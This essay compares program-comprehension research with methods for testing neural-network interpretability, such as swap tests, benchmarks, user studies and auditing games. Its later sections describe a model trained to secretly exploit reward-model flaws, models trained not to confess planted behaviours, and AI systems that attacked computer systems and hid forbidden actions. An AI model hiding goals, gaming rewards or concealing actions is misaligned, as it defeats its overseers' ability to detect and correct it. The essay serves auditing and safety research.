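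The problem may be less severe in other settings. XOR has only four cases, so there is little evidence to separate one explanation from another, and the count treats the same algorithm in two places as two explanations. Networks trained on several functions at once had fewer explanations, although the decline levelled off after four functions. But when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. In a bigger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

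Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer could draw two correct sketches of Excel for different purposes, and Méloux and colleagues mention that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions. If two explanations both predict how a network responds to a change, someone who wants to make that change can use either. The choice matters more to an auditor, because the two explanations may predict different behaviour on an untested input, and the score gives no reason to prefer either.

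### A test that untrained networks pass

The alignment map, which matches variables to activations, causes a more serious problem. Distributed alignment search uses only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity, and networks seem to represent some information nonlinearly. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without the linear restriction, and under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs it.

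The main assumptions are that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input, and that some activation at each layer leads to each possible output. Roughly speaking, a complicated enough map can then identify the inputs from their activations, compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and supply an activation that makes the network give that answer. This is possible even if the network contains nothing like the algorithm's variables.

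A map that exists in theory might be impossible to learn from examples, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. In one task, a text introduces two people, Juana and Kristi, and then says that Kristi gave something to somebody. The model has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, the order in which the names appear. With a flexible map, the IIA on new examples was 100 per cent for language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

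The ploeh blog warns about this situation in software, where a test still passes after someone has broken the code. Researchers can use a similar remedy here by repeating the whole procedure on an untrained network of the same design before they trust a high IIA. If the untrained network scores just as high, the score comes from the map.

Simple maps did better on this check. In the largest model, which has 410 million parameters, the IIA for linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's ability to do the task, and came close to perfect only after full training. Even flexible maps sometimes failed in practice. In a different task, one algorithm's IIA stayed at about 50 per cent with every type of map, apparently because the maps were still not powerful enough. So a high score can still be informative, but the theorem means that it depends on an assumption about how networks represent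 information.

### Making the test harder to pass

The most common safeguard is to allow only linear maps. This excludes maps that perform the computation themselves, but it also excludes true explanations if the network represents a variable non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Earlier researchers had the same argument about probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from activations, and never settled it. Some of their practices are still useful, such as reporting how a probe's accuracy rises with its complexity.

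*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) avoids the choice by fixing the map in advance. The method replaces parts of a network to produce a smaller one, and each variable in the explanation is an activation that the smaller network keeps. The map is not trained, so it cannot learn the answers. The drawback is that the explanation's variables must be the network's own activations, whether or not people can understand them.

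Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest explanation that passes is enough. Simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and it is hard to justify rejecting a completely different explanation just for having one more component. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to give a causal reason for ignoring the parts it leaves out. They also suggest using several different tests.

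The sample of swaps matters as well. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, argues that a score is meaningful only for a stated range of inputs and swaps. If each variable has a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, the test is much milder than if the chance is 50 per cent, so the two scores support different claims. Asiaee also calculates how many swaps a given precision requires. To be within ε of the true score with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to use

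n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

randomly chosen swaps. For a margin of 5 percentage points and 95 per cent confidence, this is 738. For a margin of 1 point, it is 18,445. The formula applies only if researchers fix the number beforehand, but they often watch the results and stop when they look good. Asiaee provides other bounds that remain valid in that case, and found that the data did not support some apparent differences between methods. Better statistics prevent researchers from reading too much into a small sample, but they do not help to choose between explanations that all have a true score of 1.

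The swap test can check an explanation against a network much as one checks a design against code, at least for explanations with a few variables, if it uses a simple map, varied pairs and an untrained network for comparison. A pass is good evidence that the network carries the variable and uses it as the explanation states, but other explanations could also pass.

### When do two networks share an explanation?

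If many descriptions fit, it would help to know which of them amount to the same thing. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes that two explanations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. Nobody can check every network, so the paper offers an estimate, called congruity. For networks A and B, it works as follows:

1. Make a variant of A by altering components outside its circuit. These do not affect the behaviour, so the same explanation should apply to the variant.
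2. Measure whether A's activations are more similar to the variant's or to B's, allowing for linear transformations.
3. Do the same with a variant of B, and repeat both comparisons many times.

A network should be closer to its own variant in about half of the comparisons if A and B share an explanation, and in nearly all of them if they don't. If a network is closer to its own variant in *s* of 2n comparisons, the congruity is 1 − |s/n − 1|, which should be near 1 for a shared explanation and near 0 for different ones.

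The researchers tested this on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for the task, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same program, but averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. On the task with the two names, it averaged 0.13 between models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the families. This fits earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families.

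Someone who has explained a small Pythia model could use this to judge whether the explanation probably holds for a larger one. But congruity does not show what the shared explanation is, or whether a proposed one is true. It also depends on someone having correctly identified the circuit, because otherwise the variants might work differently from the original.

### Practising on systems with known answers

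Researchers can also test their methods on a system that people already understand. Jonas and Kording did this for neuroscience in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles, as it ran three video games, and analysed it with methods that neuroscientists use on brains.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment in which researchers disabled a chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. But a transistor performs a tiny step in a general operation, such as adding two numbers, so it would be wrong to call one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor". Other methods also found patterns in the chip's activity without revealing how it processes information.

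Researchers can make the same mistake with networks when ablation damages one task and spares others. On the chip, an interchange intervention would be more informative. Someone could swap the contents of a register, a small store for one number, between two runs and predict the result of the next addition. But they would first need the idea that the chip has registers, which the other methods failed to provide.

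For networks, Tracr's compiled programs can serve as test cases, but their weights are so tidy that a method might succeed on them and fail on ordinary networks. To build InterpBench (2024), Gupta and colleagues started with a known circuit and trained a transformer until swaps inside the circuit had the intended effects and swaps elsewhere had none. The mechanism is therefore known even though the weights come from training. Some of the earlier evidence that the worse of two circuits can score higher on faithfulness came from these models.

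In a separate track of *MIB*, participants receive a causal model and have to find where a language model represents one of its variables. IIA determines their score. Distributed alignment search did best, while the features of sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. This counts against sparse autoencoders as a way to find variables, but the comparison favours distributed alignment search, which trains on the causal model's answers. The causal model is also a hypothesis rather than a known answer, because these language models learned in the ordinary way.

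The networks whose correct explanations are most certain are thus the least like ordinary ones. InterpBench's networks have more natural weights than Tracr's, but their training forces each one to follow a short program and keeps the other components from interfering. Ordinary training imposes neither constraint, although the results in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* suggest that it sometimes produces short programs anyway. A method that fails on InterpBench is unlikely to work on a language model, but success there is weaker evidence, because the method only had to find the kind of mechanism built into the test networks.

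## Do these tools help anyone understand better?

Because a correct explanation can still be useless to its reader, researchers in program comprehension judge a tool by comparing what people can do with and without it. Few software tools have been tested this way, though some of the tested ones helped a great deal. Such tests are also rare in interpretability. In a 2026 benchmark, AI agents looked for flaws that researchers had planted in language models, and they did better with tools that only query the model than with tools that examine its internals.

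### How to measure understanding

Siegmund describes three ways to measure understanding, which nobody can observe directly. One is the think-aloud study, in which people say what they are thinking as they work, and researchers transcribe and analyse the recordings. This shows how someone reaches an answer. For example, Shaft and Vessey found that programmers state hypotheses when they know a program's field and draw inferences from the code when they don't. But the analysis is so tedious that many researchers avoid the method.

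A second approach is to test memory, because people remember code better if they have understood it. In the 1970s, Shneiderman asked programmers to recall a program with its statements either in working order or scrambled. They recalled the working version better, and the difference was larger for more experienced programmers. Weiser used the same idea when he tested whether programmers recognised slices. Memory tests suit only short programs.

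The most direct way to measure understanding is to give people tasks with right answers, such as predicting a program's output or finding a bug, and record how many they get right and how long they take. To test a tool this way, researchers also need a control group that does the same tasks without it.

The two groups should differ only in the tool, which is hard to arrange. Hanenberg wanted to know whether checking the types of values before a program runs saves time. He couldn't just compare Java with PHP, because they differ in many other ways. He invented a language with two versions that differed only in this respect, wrote a basic editor for it, and interviewed the participants to balance the groups' experience. The comparison was fair, but the participants worked with a language and an editor that nobody uses in practice.

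Siegmund counts 39 factors that can distort such an experiment, including motivation and familiarity with the editor. If each factor had only two levels and each combination needed five people, the experiment would need 2^39 × 5 participants, or about 2.7 trillion. Researchers must therefore hold most factors constant and accept that their results may not apply elsewhere. Repeating an experiment under other conditions would help, but only 8 per cent of the papers in one of her surveys described a replication.

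She also complains that researchers release new tools almost every month and rarely evaluate them properly. One of her examples is her own tool, View Infinity, which seven developers tried for 30 minutes. She puts that evaluation in the category of "I showed it my friends and they liked it".

### A tool that passed

Cornelissen and colleagues gave their tool, Extravis, a much harder test. Extravis displays an execution trace in two linked views. One arranges the program's parts in a circle and draws the calls between them, and the other shows every call in chronological order.

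The 34 participants were mostly doctoral and master's students, with six people from industry. They studied Checkstyle, a Java program of 57,000 lines that checks whether code follows style rules. Half of them had only Eclipse, a standard programming environment, and the other half had Eclipse and Extravis. The researchers balanced the groups on five kinds of self-rated expertise. They set eight open questions, each worth up to four points, and Checkstyle's lead developer reviewed the model answers. These are the results for the first six questions:

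| | Eclipse only | Eclipse and Extravis |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 77.0 minutes | 59.9 minutes |
| Average score | 12.5 out of 24 | 17.9 out of 24 |

Both differences are large and statistically significant. The tool helped most when people had to list the calls that pass between two classes (units of Java code) as the program runs. On one such question, the average score was 3.5 points with Extravis and 1.6 without it. One of the classes inherits functions from others, so the Eclipse group had to search all of those classes, while people with Extravis could highlight the calls in the tool. The gain was smaller on a question about structure, where people had to name three classes that many others depend on but that depend on almost nothing themselves. People with Extravis could see these dependencies in the circular view. They took half as long as the others, who mostly opened one file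 after another, and scored 1.1 points more.

Extravis users did worse on the seventh question, about how a warning gets from the check that raises it to the user. They didn't know what to look for in the trace, while the Eclipse group picked a check and followed its code. The published totals leave out this question and the eighth, because three people stopped before finishing. The omission favours Extravis, but the gap on the seventh question was only about a quarter of a point, so including it would hardly change the scores.

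Other features of the design matter more. The researchers built the tool, wrote the questions and marked the answers. They also recorded the traces, so the Extravis group never had to work out which run of the program would be informative. The control group had no traces, so the benefit might come from the trace itself or from the way Extravis displays it. The benefit also depends on the program. Cornelissen and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Quante, in which another kind of run-time diagram clearly helped 25 students with one program but not with a second.

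How much people use a tool is a poor substitute for such measurements. The Extravis group estimated that they spent 70 per cent of their time using it, but people may also return to a feature repeatedly because it frustrates them. A good result also does not mean that people will adopt a tool. According to Siegmund, developers hardly use visualisations of source code.

### Votes and measurements

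Studies of decompilers show how much the choice of measure matters. *ALT4Decompile* (2025) presents a decompiler based on a language model. In its user study, 12 people compared several decompilations of the same functions and voted on which had the best comments and variable names, which best preserved the original function's behaviour, which would need the least debugging and which helped them most overall. The new decompiler received the most votes, and the least experienced participants benefited most.

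People can reasonably vote on which comments they find helpful, but whether code preserves a function's behaviour is a matter of fact, better checked by running it on test cases. The neat but faulty version of the width-and-height function would probably have done well in a vote. Votes also don't measure understanding, since people may prefer one version without understanding it any better.

In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) surveyed 153 practitioners about their use of language models, then observed 24 novices and 24 experts reverse engineering two binaries like those in hacking competitions. The study draws on more than 109 hours of this work. With a language model's help, novices understood the software about twice as fast and reached the level of the experts, mainly because the model summarised functions for them. The experts showed almost no improvement.

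An average over all 48 people would have hidden this difference. A language model's summary gives beginners information they lack, much of which experts can already get from the code. The same may be true of labels for a network's features, so a test of them should include both newcomers and people who have studied similar networks for years.

### Predicting how people read code

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so a model that predicted their answers would be useful. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) tried Centaur, a version of the language model Llama 3.1 further trained on data from 160 psychology experiments.

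They looked for data in 95 articles from an earlier mapping study by Wyrich and colleagues, which surveys how researchers design comprehension experiments. Sixty-two of the articles had no link to their data and materials. Of the remaining 33 studies, 14 had tasks that would not work as prompts, four had data that nobody could supply and six had incomplete data, which left nine. The 14 may be good studies, but the missing links and data mean that outsiders cannot recheck much of what the field has published.

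For each answer that a participant gave, Lehmen and colleagues calculated how unlikely the model had considered it:

error = −log(probability of the participant's actual answer)

The average error was 1.63 for Centaur and 1.85 for the original Llama. With natural logarithms, this means Centaur typically gave the real answer a probability of about 20 per cent, and Llama about 16 per cent. Centaur did better in seven of the nine studies. The other two concerned "atoms of confusion", short patterns of code that people often misread, where a warning would be especially useful.

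Centaur does predict individual answers better than Llama, but only slightly, and that does not make it a replacement for participants. Researchers who evaluate a tool need to know how much better people do with it than without it, and this small improvement does not establish that Centaur could predict that difference.

### Can people predict what a unit responds to?

Interpretability has some careful experiments of its own, mostly on vision networks. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) tested feature visualisations, which are synthetic images optimised to activate one unit as strongly as possible. Participants studied these images for a unit, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. They were right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But when they instead studied ordinary photographs that strongly activated the unit, which the researchers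 had included only as a baseline, they were right 92 per cent of the time.

In a second experiment that year, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether feature visualisations help people predict causal effects on a unit. Participants saw a photograph with a patch covering one of two places and had to predict which position would affect the unit more. They were right 68 per cent of the time with feature visualisations, 66 to 67 per cent with other kinds of example images, and 60 per cent with no examples. Feature visualisations therefore improved accuracy by eight percentage points over having no examples, although a comparison with guessing would have suggested 18.

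Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) then used the first kind of task to compare nine vision models, collecting more than 120,000 responses. Units in newer and larger models were no easier to understand than those in GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), the network the Distill contributors had studied. In 2024, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the participants with an automatic measure that agreed well with human results, and applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 models. Automatic scoring of feature labels in language models is a similar test.

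All these tests measure whether someone can predict when a unit is active, which is like asking programmers what a variable holds. The programmer who copied `NCHNGE = NCHNGE + 1` could have answered that question correctly, but he still made the wrong change.

### Auditing games

An auditing game is closer to a maintenance task. One group of researchers plants a flaw in a model, and others try to find it. The first group knows what the flaw is, so success is easy to judge.

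In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the systems that rate a model's answers during training, by exploiting their flaws. The researchers had invented these flaws and described them in the model's training documents. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not.

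This shows that an audit can succeed, but not that interpretability tools were the reason, because the successful teams could also search the training data. One model and four teams are also too few to compare methods.

*AuditBench* (2026) makes such comparisons possible by replacing the teams with an AI agent. It contains 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation or loyalty to a country. Asking a model directly does not reveal its behaviour. The same agent investigates the models with different sets of tools, so differences in its success are due to the tools. Tools that examine a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only prompt the model, particularly those that use another language model to write a wide variety of prompts.

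Some tools that produced good evidence by themselves did not help the agent find the behaviour. Similarly, the Extravis users who could not trace the warning had the information in front of them but didn't know where to look. A tool's value to an investigator therefore depends only partly on its accuracy.

The results also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from example conversations, and training a model not to confess made auditing harder. Flaws that arise by accident may differ from planted ones, so a tool's success on planted flaws is weak evidence of how often it would find accidental ones.

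Liu and Yang's experiment with hospital data includes a good example of a fair control, a condition in which GPT-6 Astra had only the network's predictions. Without it, the experiment would have seemed to show that reading weights is useful.

### An experiment for one interpretability tool

With a few changes, the design of the Extravis experiment would work for testing whether natural-language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, help people understand a model.

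The participants would be engineers who have tested language models but had no part in developing the tool, and a short test would replace the self-ratings of expertise. Each person would examine 12 models, eight with a planted flaw and four without. The researchers would divide them into three groups:

| Group | Access |
|---|---|
| 1 | Can question the model and search its training data |
| 2 | The same, plus the autoencoder's descriptions of activations |
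| 3 | The same as group 1, plus descriptions that another language model writes from the text alone |

Group 3 is there because a language model can often guess from a text what another model might be "thinking". If groups 2 and 3 do equally well, the activations have added nothing. Participants would choose which prompts and tokens to examine, because researchers who chose helpful ones would give away part of the answer.

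For each model, participants would say whether it has a flaw and what triggers it, predict how it will respond to ten new prompts, and choose which training examples to remove. The researchers could check that choice by retraining the model without those examples. They would record correct answers, time and confidence. They would also count false alarms on the four models without flaws, because otherwise a tool that makes every model look suspicious would score well. The person marking the answers would not know which group each participant was in.

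The number of participants depends on how large an effect the researchers want to be able to detect. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual level of significance, each group needs about

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people. Here d is the difference between the group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. For the times in the Extravis experiment, d was about 1.1, and 13 people per group would be enough to detect an effect of that size. An effect half as large as the spread would take 63 per group, or 189 people in all.

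Few laboratories could recruit 189 qualified people, but running an AI agent that many times is easy. However, 63 runs of one agent are more like one person's repeated attempts than like 63 people, so the result might not hold for other agents or for human readers. It would make sense to use agents to compare many tools and then test the best ones with people.

### How much understanding is enough?

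All these tests reward people for understanding enough to do a task. Professional programmers already work this way, reading large programs only as needed. Siegmund cites observations that they care more about finishing the job than about understanding the code. The Microsoft engineer who reorganised part of Excel likewise ignored whatever did not matter for his task.

Two of the leading interpretability teams have moved in this direction. In December 2025, members of Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explains that they judge their progress by proxy tasks, tests on today's models that stand in for those problems. Program comprehension researchers measure understanding in much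 the same way.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long aimed to understand networks fully, described a similar change on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that over the past year the team has moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason he gives is that people can learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems have already attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" then, and its activations may contain evidence that its output does not.

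Lindsey also reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating activations into text is working well enough for Anthropic to base monitors on it. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

There is still a case for the larger aim. In the pseudonymous blog post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) revisits the hopes of Elhage and colleagues (2021), who wanted to explain known safety problems, find unknown ones, and perhaps even anticipate those of "powerful future models that have not yet been built". A tool that explains one incident at a time does only the first of these. Proxy tasks have a related weakness, because researchers can only build them for problems they have already thought of.

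The larger aim may also be closer than it seemed. testingthewaters discusses recent work in which the interpretability company Goodfire argues that neurons in transformers are easier to interpret than most researchers had assumed. In a mixture-of-experts model, removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations increased the prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. This suggests that someone studying the model could ignore many of its activations. But an average over ordinary text is weak evidence about rare behaviour, and a hidden trigger might depend on activations that rarely matter otherwise.

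Maintainers can work with partial understanding because they have ways to limit what they miss, such as static slicing, which finds all the code that could affect a given value. Interpretability has no comparable guarantee for a large network. Partial understanding of a network is therefore most useful when there is something specific to explain, such as a cyberattack that a model has carried out, because investigators can start from the incident and test what they find. It is much less useful for showing that a model has no hidden trigger, because the trigger could be in a part of the network that nobody has explained.
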